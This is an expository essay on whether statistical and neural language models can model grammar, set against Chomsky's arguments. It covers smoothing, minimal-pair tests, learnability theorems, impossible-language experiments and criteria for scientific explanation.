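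A *word-pair model* calculates a sentence's probability by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the one before it. Suppose the whole corpus is "the dog slept", "the cat slept" and "the dog barked". If the model uses the observed proportions as its probabilities, it gives the new sentence "the cat barked" a probability of zero, because "barked" never follows "cat" in the corpus.

*Smoothing* means moving some probability from what has occurred to what has not. The simplest method, Laplacian smoothing, pretends that every possible pair occurred once more than it did. The corpus has five different words, so each count goes up by one and each total by five:

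| Step | Occurrences | Probability without smoothing | Probability with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" begins a sentence | 3 of 3 | 1 | 4/8 |
| "cat" follows "the" | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | 2/8 |
| "barked" follows "cat" | 0 of 1 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Whole sentence | | 0 | 1/48 |

The reversal of "the cat barked", "barked cat the", has probability 1/8 × 1/5 × 1/6 = 1/240. Neither string is in the corpus, but the grammatical one is five times as probable.

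Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, points out that a smoothing method due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good had appeared in print in 1953, before Chomsky wrote. Treating observed proportions as probabilities is a familiar mistake in statistics, like drawing a curve through every data point, random errors included. Kornai makes a similar point in *The counterrevolutionary*, a polemic against Chomsky's early work, arguing that a corpus is a finite sample and that the frequency of a string in it is not the string's probability.

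Smoothing alone does not refute the example about green ideas, however. If, as Chomsky assumed, no pair of words from either string had ever occurred, Laplacian smoothing would give every pair a count of one. The two products would then differ only because their first words, "colorless" and "furiously", are not equally common, so a smoothed word-pair model would give the strings almost the same probability.

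### Two hundred thousand to one

Pereira got round this with categories of words. His model predicts the next word in two steps, first choosing one of 16 classes on the basis of the current word and then choosing a word from that class:

P(next word | current word) = Σ P(class | current word) × P(next word | class)

Suppose a class made up mostly of verbs has a 20 per cent chance of being chosen after "ideas", and "sleep" makes up a thousandth of that class. That class alone gives "sleep" a probability of 0.0002 after "ideas", even if the pair has never occurred, and the other 15 classes in the sum can add to it. The classes also reduce the number of parameters, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words has ten billion possible pairs, but linking words to 16 classes and classes back to words takes only 3.2 million probabilities.

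Pereira trained a program on newspaper text without labelling any words as nouns or verbs. He used expectation maximisation, the procedure IBM used to link French and English words. The program gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times the probability of the same words in reverse order. Each string has four word pairs, so if the advantage were spread evenly, each pair in the grammatical sentence would be about 21 times as probable as its counterpart.

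Newspapers sometimes quote Chomsky's sentence, so it might have been in the training data for Norvig's model. To rule this out, he trained a cruder model, with Laplacian smoothing and no categories, on Google's collection of books published from 1800 to 1954. This model still gave the sentence about 10,000 times the probability of its reversal.

Because the model had no categories, most of that advantage presumably came from word pairs that had occurred, though Chomsky assumed they had not. Norvig says that all of the pairs had. Kornai found "ideas sleep" in a book of 1868, "colorless green" in an 1887 article on chemical analysis, and "sleep furiously" in a book of 1932.

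The two calculations disprove Chomsky's claim that no such model could tell the strings apart. They are weaker evidence about whether such models capture the grammar, because telling a sentence from its reversal is an easy test. In *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*, Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues (2018) calculated that a model based on word triples favours the sentence over its reversal by only about 38 to 1. They then tested all 120 possible orders of the five words, so that only word order could affect the result.

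People recruited online compared every order of the five words with every other, judging each of the 7,140 pairs four times. The researchers turned the results into scores with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players. Three orders scored higher than Chomsky's, among them "green colorless ideas sleep furiously". When Chomsky's sentence was compared with another order, the triple-based model's preference differed from people's in 35 per cent of cases. The figure was 12 per cent for a recurrent neural network, which reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary. Both models were trained on the same 100 million words of British English, so the error rate depended a good deal on the kind of model.

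### Correct and probable

Norvig notes with approval that his kind of model also finds both of Chomsky's strings extremely improbable beside "Effective green products sell well". A grammar that only sorts strings into good and bad cannot make that comparison. For Chomsky's side, this is exactly what is wrong with probability as a measure of grammar, because it lowers the score of a perfectly grammatical sentence. Katzir sets out the four possible combinations in his 2026 lecture:

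| Katzir's example | Is it correct? | Is it probable? |
|---|---|---|
| Kim danced | yes | yes |
| The lettuce the cabbage saw absconded | yes | no |
| The key to the cabinets were missing | no | yes |
| The a dog saw | no | no |

The sentence about the lettuce is correct, since English allows "the lettuce the cabbage saw" just as it allows "the man the police saw", but people rarely have reason to say it. "The key to the cabinets were missing" is an error that people do make, because they match the verb to the nearby plural "cabinets". Katzir argues that the difference between correct and probable is fundamental to human thought, in art, morals and science as well as language, and that language models output only probabilities.

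The table establishes that the two notions differ. It doesn't establish that probability contains no information about correctness, because its four examples contain different words and have different meanings. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, describe how the various influences combine. A speaker has a message *m* and either expresses it correctly (*g* = 1) or makes an error (*g* = 0). The probability of a string *s* is then

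P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

added up over all messages and both values of *g*. Suppose that speakers make an error in one sentence out of a hundred, and that each sentence has ten equally likely errors. Any particular error then makes a string about a thousand times less probable than the correct version. Here are two invented messages, one that people express fairly often and one that they hardly ever do:

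| Message | Correct sentence | Same sentence with one error |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² |
| Rare | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁷ |

The faulty version of the common message is a hundred times as probable as the correct version of the rare one. Something similar happens in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", evidently because Earth has one moon and people seldom write about several.

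Sentence length causes a further problem. In 2024 Evelina Leivada and colleagues argued that if probability measured grammaticality, some cut-off should separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. No such cut-off can exist for raw probability. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so at most a million strings can have a probability of one in a million or more. English has infinitely many sentences, because any sentence can be made longer, so almost all of them fall below any cut-off above zero. Language models give every string a nonzero probability, so they must rank some ungrammatical strings above infinitely many grammatical sentences.

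### Minimal pairs

In each row of the table of invented messages, the correct sentence is a thousand times as probable as the incorrect one, because the probability of the message cancels. This is why researchers test models on *minimal pairs*, two strings that differ in a single feature, such as "The key to the cabinets was missing" and "The key to the cabinets were missing". A model that has learned agreement should assign a higher probability to the version with "was", however likely or unlikely it finds sentences about keys and cabinets.

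Hu and colleagues tested their account on about 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese, some of them deliberately implausible. The probabilities of the two strings in a pair rose and fell together, as expected if both depend mainly on the message. If probability depended on grammar alone, all the ungrammatical strings would have much the same tiny probability. The correlation was generally weaker when the two strings differed more in meaning, which the researchers measured with another neural network.

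They then mixed all the English strings together, ignoring the pairs, and measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical string scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. No model exceeded 75 per cent, however the scores were corrected, and averaging scores over the length of the string worked best. Chomsky's prediction that grammatical and ungrammatical strings would be scattered through a list ranked by probability was therefore largely right, even for Llama 3, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion words and word fragments.

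On the minimal pairs, the models scored the grammatical string higher about 80 per cent of the time. Hu and colleagues treat this as evidence that models respond to grammar in a way that the mixed list obscures. But controlling for the message raised that share by only about five points over the best result without the control.

Some of the remaining errors may come from badly matched pairs. One pair that the researchers found among examples from *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal of grammatical theory, compares a sentence about bruised apples falling to a lower deck with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". Comparing these two reveals little about grammar. Sprouse and colleagues had earlier tested their word-triple model and recurrent network on 137 contrasts from the same journal and 104 from a textbook. The models ranked the wrong string higher in 23 to 24 per cent of the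 journal contrasts and 12 to 15 per cent of the textbook ones.

A defender of this view could excuse any model that prefers the ungrammatical string by saying that the messages were not close enough, much as a linguist can blame an awkward sentence on performance. The measure of similarity in meaning partly guards against this, since it is independent of the result. It worked less well when Hu and colleagues compared the models with human ratings. In English, the models' preferences matched people's more closely when the strings in a pair had similar meanings, but in Chinese there was no clear sign of this.

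Leivada and colleagues object to minimal pairs for a different reason. People can judge a single sentence without comparing it to another version, so a model that needs the comparison differs from people. Hu and colleagues answer that a fair test has to suit what is being tested, and that one should not judge a squirrel's intelligence by its skill with a Rubik's cube. Their reply justifies using minimal pairs to find out what a model has learned, but it does not remove the difference. A speaker can use a judgement about a single new sentence, and a probability alone does not provide one.

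Language models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet their probabilities are poor at separating grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. The example with invented numbers suggests a reason. Its speakers make an error only once in a hundred sentences, so a sample of their output is mostly grammatical. A linguist collecting test strings chooses freely among rare and common messages, and so far more often finds grammatical and ungrammatical strings whose probabilities overlap.

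### Graded grammaticality

All of this assumes that a string is either grammatical or not, which Norvig thinks is wrong. Dictionaries list "quake" as a verb without an object, so "The earth quaked" is grammatical and "It quaked her bowels" should not be, but somebody wrote the second sentence. If a theory has only two categories, linguists must either dismiss that sentence as an error, without a reason from the theory, or allow "quake" to take an object, which would probably let in many sentences that sound wrong. A probabilistic model can assign "quake" a high probability of having no object and a low probability of having one.

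He adds that speakers disagree about some sentences, and that the same speaker may accept a sentence one day and reject it the next. Languages also change gradually, which he illustrates with a joke from Abney. If the great change in English vowels had happened in each person's head at a single moment, a publican might one day have served eel to a fifteenth-century Englishman who ordered ale every day, because the publican's own vowels had not yet changed.

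Someone who divides sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical can accept that "quake" is occasionally used with an object. The toy grammar gave its rules different probabilities while still ruling some strings out entirely, and a grammar of English could include "quake" with an object as a permitted but rare use. How often people use a rule is then a separate question from whether the rule exists. The difficulty is deciding which rare uses to include. A smoothed model avoids that decision by giving every string some probability, but for the same reason it doesn't separate grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones.

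Graded judgements do not prove that the category behind them is graded. In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman found that people rated 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, although everyone knows that a whole number is either odd or not. Sprouse and colleagues explain that linguists who work with categorical grammars expect ratings to vary for reasons outside the grammar, including how hard a sentence is to process, how plausible it is, and how the experimenter asked the question. "The horse raced past the barn fell" is grammatical but gets poor ratings because it is hard to process. Yes-or-no answers can also average to a graded score when speakers disagree.

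Jey Han Lau, Alexander Clark and Shalom Lappin made the strongest attempt to use graded judgments of acceptability as evidence that grammatical knowledge is probabilistic. They used Google Translate to translate 500 English sentences into each of four other languages and back, which produced 2,000 sentences with various faults. They asked people to rate these sentences and compared the ratings with the probabilities from several models, corrected for sentence length and word frequency. Their trigram (three-word) model accounted for 17 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and their recurrent network for 28 per cent.

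Sprouse and colleagues applied the same correction to their own versions of the two models, using examples from the journal and the textbook. They also converted each score into a yes or no, with whatever cut-off fitted the ratings best, and compared it with the linguists' published labels:

| Source of sentences | Variation explained by graded scores | By yes-or-no version of the scores | By linguists' labels |
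|---|---|---|---|
| *Linguistic Inquiry* | 13–15% | 14–18% | 61% |
| Textbook | 27–31% | 26–29% | 75% |

The graded scores did no better than the yes-or-no versions, so the extra detail that Norvig values added little in these models. The linguists' labels did far better, but the comparison favours them, as Sprouse and colleagues acknowledge for the journal sentences, because the labels record linguists' own judgements of the same sentences that people then rated. Nobody has written a single explicit grammar that would produce all the journal labels, whereas the models had to calculate their scores from text alone.

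The ratings cannot settle whether grammaticality comes in degrees. When the sentences were ordered from worst to best, their average ratings rose smoothly, with no gap between bad sentences and good ones. The ratings did cluster at two levels, but linguists had picked most of the examples as contrasts between a good sentence and a bad one, which would produce two clusters whether or not grammaticality comes in degrees. A categorical grammar would gain real support if it could predict the ratings when combined with separate measurements of memory, plausibility and the other influences. Sprouse and colleagues concede that no such theory exists, and add that very few areas of cognitive science have a complete theory of their data.

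## Whether a trained language model can be a theory of language

A linguist's grammar of English is a theory in the ordinary sense because it states rules that others can read and test. A large language model has billions of parameters and no readable rules, yet it writes English far better than any explicit grammar can. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argued in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* that such models are genuine theories of language, and that their success undermines nearly everything Chomsky's school has claimed about how people learn to speak.

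The linguists Kodner, Payne and Heinz replied in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* that a model can predict language without explaining it, and Katzir agrees. Futrell and Mahowald want to keep linguistic theory and use language models as *model systems* that researchers can take apart to get ideas about human language. Suzuki and Sugawara (2026) argue in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* that current models show only how language could be learned, and nobody has yet shown that people learn it that way.

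### What Gold and Horning proved

The fifth claim that Norvig attributed to Chomsky was that there is proof that statistical models cannot learn language. The best-known proof of this kind is by E. Mark Gold, from 1967. In Gold's setup, a learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from a language, which eventually includes every sentence in it, and guesses a grammar after each one. The learner succeeds if the guesses eventually settle on a correct grammar. Gold proved that no learner can succeed with every language in a family that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one.

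Suppose the only word is "ha". The smallest language contains just "ha", the next contains "ha" and "ha ha", and so on, while the infinite language allows any number of repetitions. A teacher says "ha" until the learner guesses the smallest language, which must happen eventually if the learner can learn that language. The teacher then adds "ha ha" and repeats the two sentences until the learner guesses the second language, then adds "ha ha ha", and continues this way forever. Every string of "ha"s eventually appears, so the learner hears a proper sample of the infinite language but changes its guess infinitely often.

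Learners can cope with much larger families of languages if the teacher also marks strings as ungrammatical, but parents seldom do this reliably. Many linguists concluded that children must be born with a restricted set of grammars to choose from. Piantadosi recalls that his undergraduate syntax textbook contained such a "proof" that parts of syntax are innate. The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Some restriction on the languages a learner considers would avoid the problem, but it need not concern grammar. A learner who never considered finite languages would not be misled by the teacher in the example. Parents also don't choose their sentences to keep a child guessing wrong.

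In 1969 James Horning dropped the assumption that a hostile teacher chooses the sentences a learner hears. He assumed instead that a probabilistic grammar, which has a probability on each rule, produces them at random. He showed that a learner can then find the right grammar from correct sentences alone, because missing sentences become evidence. Suppose a learner must decide whether a language allows any number of "ha"s in a sentence or at most three. If the language is infinite, and half of its sentences have one "ha", a quarter have two, an eighth have three and so on, then one sentence in eight is longer than three words. The chance that a hundred sentences include none longer than three is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. A learner who hears such a sample can safely conclude that the language stops at three.

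Norvig cited Horning's result in arguing against Chomsky, and Piantadosi relies on the same idea. Linguists ask why children never say "The dog is believed is hungry" when nobody tells them not to. Piantadosi answers that the best theory of the sentences children do hear doesn't allow it.

Horning's result does not describe children either. His procedure searches through possible grammars with no practical limit on time or data, and it assumes that the language has a grammar with nested phrases, which is a good part of what Chomsky thinks is innate. In 2007 Nick Chater and Paul Vitányi removed that assumption by using a learner that considers every language a computer could generate. But Kodner and colleagues point out that no computer can perform this learner's calculations, and that Chater and Vitányi left open how fast real learners could converge.

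Kodner and colleagues conclude that anyone who learns from limited data in limited time must start with a restricted set of hypotheses, and they compare unconstrained learning to a perpetual motion machine. Futrell and Mahowald answer that the restriction can be soft, meaning a preference for some hypotheses over others. A large neural network can represent a vast range of patterns, including pure noise, but it tends to learn some of them much sooner than others. In practice, a strong enough preference has the same effect as a strict limit, so the two sides are closer than they sound. They still disagree about whether the preference must be specific to language. Kodner and colleagues ask what such biases could be if not a form of universal grammar. Futrell and Mahowald's examples include a tendency to look for connections between nearby items, which helps with language and with many other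 tasks.

### How much text children and models need

Children hear at most about ten million words a year, according to Kodner and colleagues. At around three, most know fewer than a thousand words, yet their sentences largely follow the grammar of the people around them. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion words and word fragments, which would take a child 30,000 years to hear at ten million a year. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion, which would take one and a half million years.

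Piantadosi conceded that the models' need for more language than a child hears is their most important limitation as accounts of how children learn. He cited research in which models had acquired most of their grammar after 10 to 100 million words, and the rest of their training seemed to teach them other things, such as knowledge of the world. He predicted that, with small changes to its design, a model could learn from only as much language as a child hears. Kodner and colleagues thought this optimistic because companies had no commercial reason to work with less text.

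Researchers have since tested the prediction in the BabyLM Challenge, which limits entrants to 100 million words of training text. Suzuki and Sugawara report that the best entries scored close to Llama 2 on tests of grammar and understanding, though Llama 2 was trained on trillions of words. But many of those entries went through the same text hundreds or thousands of times, which no child does. It also takes a child ten years to hear 100 million words, yet children master most of the relevant grammar in three or four.

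The tests may also be too easy. Kodner and colleagues found that in two thirds of the subject–verb agreement items in BLiMP, a widely used set of minimal pairs, the subject noun is right next to the verb. In the rest, as in "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes", the noun the verb agrees with always comes first. A program that matched every verb to the first noun would get a perfect score without analyzing sentence structure. Success on these items is therefore only weak evidence that a model has learned the grammar.

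### The charge about impossible languages

In March 2023 Chomsky, the linguist Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published "The False Promise of ChatGPT" in *The New York Times*. They wrote that language models "are incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". An *impossible language* is an invented language with rules that linguists believe no human language could have, such as a rule that puts "not" after the third word of every sentence.

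The charge extends to language models an argument Chomsky had made at Carleton about "Can eagles that fly swim?" He had said that a method which can learn either kind of rule does not explain why human languages use only one. In a letter to the psychologist Gary Marcus, Chomsky compared such models to a physicist whose whole theory is "Anything goes." Piantadosi replied that many kinds of network can in principle approximate any function but differ greatly in how well they learn text. What a network learns easily is therefore informative, and researchers can measure it.

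Chomsky and others who made the charge had cited only one experiment, in which recurrent networks learned number agreement even from reversed sentences. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, whose co-authors include Futrell and Mahowald, ran a much larger one. They rewrote a 100-million-word English corpus by fixed procedures to make three groups of languages:

- In the scrambled languages, words come in random order, or in an order that depends only on the length of the sentence, or with the even-numbered words first and the odd-numbered ones after.
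- In the reversed languages, all or part of each sentence runs backwards.
- In the counting languages, verbs lose their endings, and a marker for singular or plural appears four words later. "They clean his very messy bookshelf" becomes "They clean his very messy bookshelf P".

Each group has a control close to English. In the control for the counting languages, for instance, the marker comes straight after the verb. The researchers trained GPT-2 small from scratch five times on each language, with different random starting points, and tested it on 10,000 new sentences throughout training.

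The models were compared by *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. A string of N words with probability P has a perplexity of P^(−1/N), so a model that gives every word a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. After about 500 training steps, the models' perplexities clearly differed. Random order was the hardest to learn, followed by the fixed scramblings, and every altered language was harder than its control. In a closer comparison of the counting languages with their control, the control models were better at rejecting misplaced markers. But the models for the counting languages had also developed orderly internal procedures for their rule, so they did learn it.

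Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, repeated the experiment in nine languages, from Danish to Hebrew, comparing each with six altered versions. GPT-2 did better on the real language in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give (p = 0.892). It did better on the real language in eight of the nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words. But it did better on the altered version in seven when the alteration reversed whole sentences, and also in seven when it swapped only the first and third words. GPT-2's performance also varied much more between real languages than between a language and its altered versions. Russian and Italian were harder for it than any altered version of the other seven languages.

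Counting wins gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one, and swapping two words leaves most of a sentence intact, so that comparison is unlikely to show much. Ziv and colleagues also divided the text into words differently and used different training settings. They admit that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a real preference for human languages should not depend on them.

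### What happens with larger models

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, compared GPT-2 with models of up to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the extra perplexity on each altered language compared with its English control:

| Alteration | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | +83.9% | +91.8% | +33.6% | +39.3% |
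| Fixed scrambling for each length | +58.3% | +36.6% | +21.8% | +17.0% |
| Even-numbered words first | +30.3% | +15.0% | +13.3% | +10.1% |
| Marker four words after the verb | +32.9% | +13.2% | +2.2% | +1.2% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | +9.9% | +6.9% | +5.5% | +2.9% |
| Whole sentence reversed | +1.1% | −0.5% | not given | not given |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models learn impossible languages nearly as well as possible ones, which supports Chomsky's claim. But they fine-tuned the larger models, which had already been trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so their comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of earlier training. Within the Qwen family, whose models were all pretrained this way, the gap for fixed scrambling stayed at about 22 per cent from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and fell only at 14 billion. The big drop in the table is between GPT-2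 and the models pretrained on English.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the gaps to shrink. Reversing a sentence, or scrambling it by a fixed rule, turns each English sentence into exactly one altered sentence with the same probability, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both. The gaps measure how far a learner is from finding the rule with the text it has, and they should be smaller for better learners. With random order, even a perfect predictor has to guess, because ten different words have 3,628,800 possible orders. A large gap there is therefore not evidence of a preference for human languages.

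Results for the simplest alteration, a complete reversal, conflict. Kallini and colleagues found it harder than English, Jia and colleagues found almost no difference, and Ziv and colleagues mostly found it easier. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, found training errors up to 2.25 times as large as for English, although they ran each condition only once. In the same study, an older type of recurrent network learned all the languages about equally well. The results evidently depend a good deal on the network, the text and the training settings. Chomsky's flat statement is too strong, since fixed scrambling is consistently harder than English for the models Jia and colleagues tested. But nobody has shown that models have a stable preference that matches the human one.

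### Whether the languages were the right ones

Kallini and colleagues admit that linguists have no agreed definition of an impossible language. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that they never compare a counting rule with a rule about phrases, which is the contrast Chomsky cares about. In their control, the marker comes directly after the verb, which is also a rule about position in a string. The other experiments on altered languages have the same weakness. A better test would compare a language that puts "not" after the subject, however long the subject is, with one that puts it after the third word.

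Research on how networks learn to form questions comes closer. From pairs like "The dog can swim" and "Can the dog swim?", a learner could infer either that the first "can" moves to the front or that the main verb's "can" does. The two rules give different results for "The eagles that can fly can swim". Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 experiment in which recurrent networks learned the first rule, which depends on word order. In 2025, Kabir Ahuja and colleagues trained language models on the same sentences with a more realistic training objective, and the models learned the second rule, which depends on structure. Since both rules fitted the training data, which rule a model learned depended on the network and the way it learned. This kind of evidence could answer Chomsky, though it covers one construction in a small artificial sample.

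People may not pass the test as clearly as the argument requires. In 2003 Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught volunteers real rules of Italian and invented rules that involved counting words. Futrell and Mahowald point out that the volunteers learned both kinds about equally fast and accurately. Supporters of Chomsky emphasise that the volunteers used different brain regions for the two. On their view, people can work out an impossible rule as a puzzle, without using the faculty that acquires language. If so, accuracy alone cannot distinguish possible rules from impossible ones in people, and it is unclear why it should in a network. The larger models in Jia and colleagues' study resemble Musso's volunteers more than they resemble infants, because they already knew a language.

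### Whether training rewards short explanations

Katzir's main objection is that training a model to predict the next word reduces only |D:H|, the length of the encoded data. Training does not penalize the length of the network itself, |H|, which a scientist looking for the best explanation would also try to keep small.

He illustrates this with a puzzle of seven strings, among them *aabbbccddd*, *abbcdd* and *aaaabccccd*. The number of *c*s always equals the number of *a*s, and the number of *d*s equals the number of *b*s. A looser hypothesis, that any number of *a*s, *b*s, *c*s and *d*s may occur in that order, is shorter to state but needs four numbers to specify each string, or 28 for all seven. The right hypothesis takes a few more symbols to state but needs only two numbers per string, or 14 in all. ChatGPT failed to find the rule, and Katzir says this was not an accident. The puzzle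 is weak evidence by itself, because a model that reasons in writing before it answers can check a proposed rule against every string, whatever its original training rewarded.

The objection to training is stronger, and Piantadosi's defence of probability is partly open to it. He writes that finding the parameters that make the data most probable is the same as finding the shortest description of the data. That is true of |D:H|, the length of the data given H, but it leaves out the length of the parameters, although he mentions elsewhere that researchers often add a penalty for complexity.

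One reply is that networks tend to find simple solutions even when they aren't explicitly trained to. Networks large enough to memorise random data often generalise well from real data, which would be hard to explain without this tendency. Another reply comes from the linguist Thomas Graf, who noticed that a large enough corpus makes the length of the grammar negligible. With trillions of words in |D:H|, adding |H| to the sum might change little. Chesi (2025), in *A Conclusive Remark on Linguistic Theorizing and Language Modeling*, accepts the danger and concludes that linguists should compare theories on a few carefully chosen contrasts, not on ever more text. He adds that a grammar should discard most of a corpus, as a summary does, whereas a file compressor must preserve every word.

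Chesi also uses length to make one of Chomsky's examples precise. Chomsky compared two tiny grammars with the same number of symbols. The first says that X can be YWB or YW, and the second says that X can be BWY or YW. He argued that only the first explains why a phrase like "in the library" is optional after "read a book", so size cannot be what matters. But the first grammar can be shortened to YW(B), with brackets for the optional part, and the second cannot be shortened, so the grammar that explains better is also the shorter one after compression.

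Katzir cites experiments in which small networks did better when their training counted both the length of the network's own description and the length of the data encoded with it. Ordinary training leaves out the first length. Large networks tend toward simple solutions anyway, but whether that tendency is strong enough to make up for the omission is an empirical question. One reason for doubt is that a network predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly without yielding the law of gravitation.

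### The argument from string statistics

Written out in full, the argument that Futrell and Mahowald call the "String Statistics Strawman" has four steps:

1. Language is a system that builds sentences from structures.
2. Language models are statistical models trained on strings.
3. Chomsky showed in 1957 that the statistics of strings are not enough to characterise such a system.
4. Language models therefore do not model language.

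The conclusion does not follow, because Chomsky's proof concerned word-chain models with a fixed memory. Futrell and Mahowald say that applying it to today's networks is like arguing from the Wright brothers' first flights that jets cannot cross the Atlantic. Researchers who alter the internal states of language models have also found representations that behave like nested phrases. Futrell and Mahowald concede that these representations are sometimes wrong and do not always generalise as people do.

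Their reply works against critics who treat "probabilistic" and "structured" as opposites, as Johan Bolhuis and colleagues do when they call the models useless for linguistics. It has less force against Katzir, who could grant that a network represents phrases and still object to how it learns. He also objects that language models do not separate competence from performance. He sees no sign that they have trouble with several clauses nested inside one another, as people do. He treats the errors they do make as gaps in their knowledge, whereas a person's errors might be lapses of memory.

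### What each position claims to explain

The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that a full explanation of any information-processing system has three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. The *computational* level describes what the system computes and why, which here is the sum of the prices. The *algorithmic* level describes how it represents the numbers and the steps it uses to add them, such as adding decimal digits with carrying or working in binary. The *implementation* level describes the physical parts that do the work, such as gears or transistors. A customer who checks the receipts can confirm the first level but learns almost nothing about the other two.

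Piantadosi makes his strongest claims at the computational level, and treats each design of network as a hypothesis about the algorithm in the mind. To show that fitting can be theorising, he imagines a physicist who does not know whether gravity falls with distance or with its square. The physicist writes

F = α/r + (1 − α)/r²

and sets α from measurements. A value near 1 favours the first theory and a value near 0 the second, so choosing a parameter is choosing a theory. A neural network, in his view, does the same over an enormous space of theories that nobody has listed. The winning theory is in its parameters, although it takes further scientific work to read it.

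Kodner and colleagues answer that physicists had already supplied both theories in this example, and the fitting was only used to choose between them. A network that predicts the motion of three bodies likewise does not rival the theory of gravity. They are right about the example, but their reply leaves open whether a network could contain a theory that nobody supplied. A more serious difficulty is that accurate predictions do not guarantee that the model contains a theory worth reading. Piantadosi's evidence that the models have captured grammar is mostly their accuracy, such as the almost 90 per cent that a version of GPT-2 scored on a large set of grammatical tests.

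Kodner and colleagues argue that a theory must give people an explanation they can understand. They compare language models to Ptolemy's astronomy, which at first fitted the planets better than Copernicus's system did but was wrong. They also argue that linguistic theory makes predictions that a model of English does not. It explains why "I think she loves herself" is fine and "I think she loves myself" is not, by requiring the pronoun to refer to the nearest suitable noun in the structure. It also predicts that no language makes its verbs agree with whichever noun comes third. Piantadosi doubts that linguists have established many such universals, and estimates that justifying one would take about 500 independent languages. The comparison with Copernicus is also weak in one respect, because his successors went on to predict the planets better than Ptolemy, while no explicit grammar yet comes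 close to a language model at predicting what people say.

Kodner and colleagues have a better case at the algorithmic level. Two systems can produce the same output by different mechanisms, as digital and analogue clocks do. Present models keep thousands of words in exact memory, which no person can do. Children learning English make irregular verbs regular in 5 to 10 per cent of cases, saying "feeled" for "felt", but make the opposite error, such as "wang" for the past tense of "wing", in under 0.2 per cent. Neural networks trained on verbs have repeatedly failed to reproduce this pattern, even when their overall accuracy was high.

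Chesi thinks critics are often wrong to focus on the trained model. A trained model corresponds to an adult speaker, and no linguist would call an adult speaker a theory of how people acquire language. The network's design and way of learning correspond to the child's innate capacity, and researchers can state them exactly and vary them. On this view, Piantadosi's claim is easier to test, because researchers can ask which designs learn a language from the experience a child has and make the mistakes children make along the way.

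Futrell and Mahowald claim less at every level. They say that linguistic theory remains the best account of what speakers know, and they use models to form hypotheses about how a brain might represent it. The linguist Philip Resnik asked why anyone should expect the inside of an alien that had learned English from text to resemble the inside of a human. They replied that dolphin scientists who could examine sharks freely would learn a great deal about hunting, even though dolphins hunt by sound and sharks detect electric fields. This justifies studying the models but, as Futrell and Mahowald accept, leaves open how much we can learn about people from any particular finding. Some linguists, including Jon Rawski and Jeffrey Heinz, who wrote that "the sheep becomes a wolf" by the end of the original article, suspect that its claims are less modest than they appear.

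Suzuki and Sugawara try to say what a model can establish without resembling a brain. They distinguish a *how-possibly explanation*, which shows one way something could come about, from a *how-actually explanation*, which identifies the mechanism that produced it. Their example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling placed two kinds of counters on a grid and moved any that had too few neighbours of their own kind. Strongly separated districts appeared even when each counter needed only about a third of its neighbours to match. Many people had believed that such division required strong prejudice. The model showed that it does not, though it did not show how any real city became divided.

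A language model can challenge the belief that nobody could learn grammar without innate knowledge of it. For a model to do more than that, Suzuki and Sugawara require that it take in the same sort of input as people, reproduce their behaviour broadly, and correspond in its inner workings to the brain. They think some networks for recognising objects meet this standard, because successive layers match successive stages of the brain's visual pathway. Language models do not meet it yet. Their predictions underestimate how much people slow down when reading sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell". One team reported in 2021 that language models predicted brain activity during reading very well, but another found in 2024 that sentence length and word position accounted for much of that success.

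The value of a how-possibly explanation depends on which claim of impossibility it refutes. A model trained on hundreds of billions of words refutes the claim that no general learner could acquire grammar from text, a claim that Horning's theorem had already made doubtful. A model trained on 100 million words, with hundreds of passes over them, refutes a stronger claim. To refute Chomsky's claim about children, a model would have to learn grammar from a single pass over about 30 million words, most of them spoken.

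## What counts as success for a scientific model

Chomsky described two concepts of success to Katz, closeness to the data and understanding. Scientists and philosophers have used at least six standards, and a model can meet some of them and fail others. Suppose that a harbour master has noted barometer readings and storms for many years, and now works by the rule that a storm follows whenever the needle drops sharply:

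| Standard | What a model has to do | The harbour master's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to known data | Match the records that went into it | Good |
| Prediction of new data | Get new cases right when they arise in the same way as the old ones | Good, since it works next winter too |
| Prediction under intervention | Get the result right when somebody changes something | Bad, since pushing the needle down brings no storm |
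| Explanation | Identify what produces the result | Bad, since changes in the atmosphere produce both the reading and the storm |
| Understanding by people | Let a person see why the result follows, and roughly what would follow in other cases | Poor |
| Usefulness | Help somebody do something | Good, since ships stay in port |

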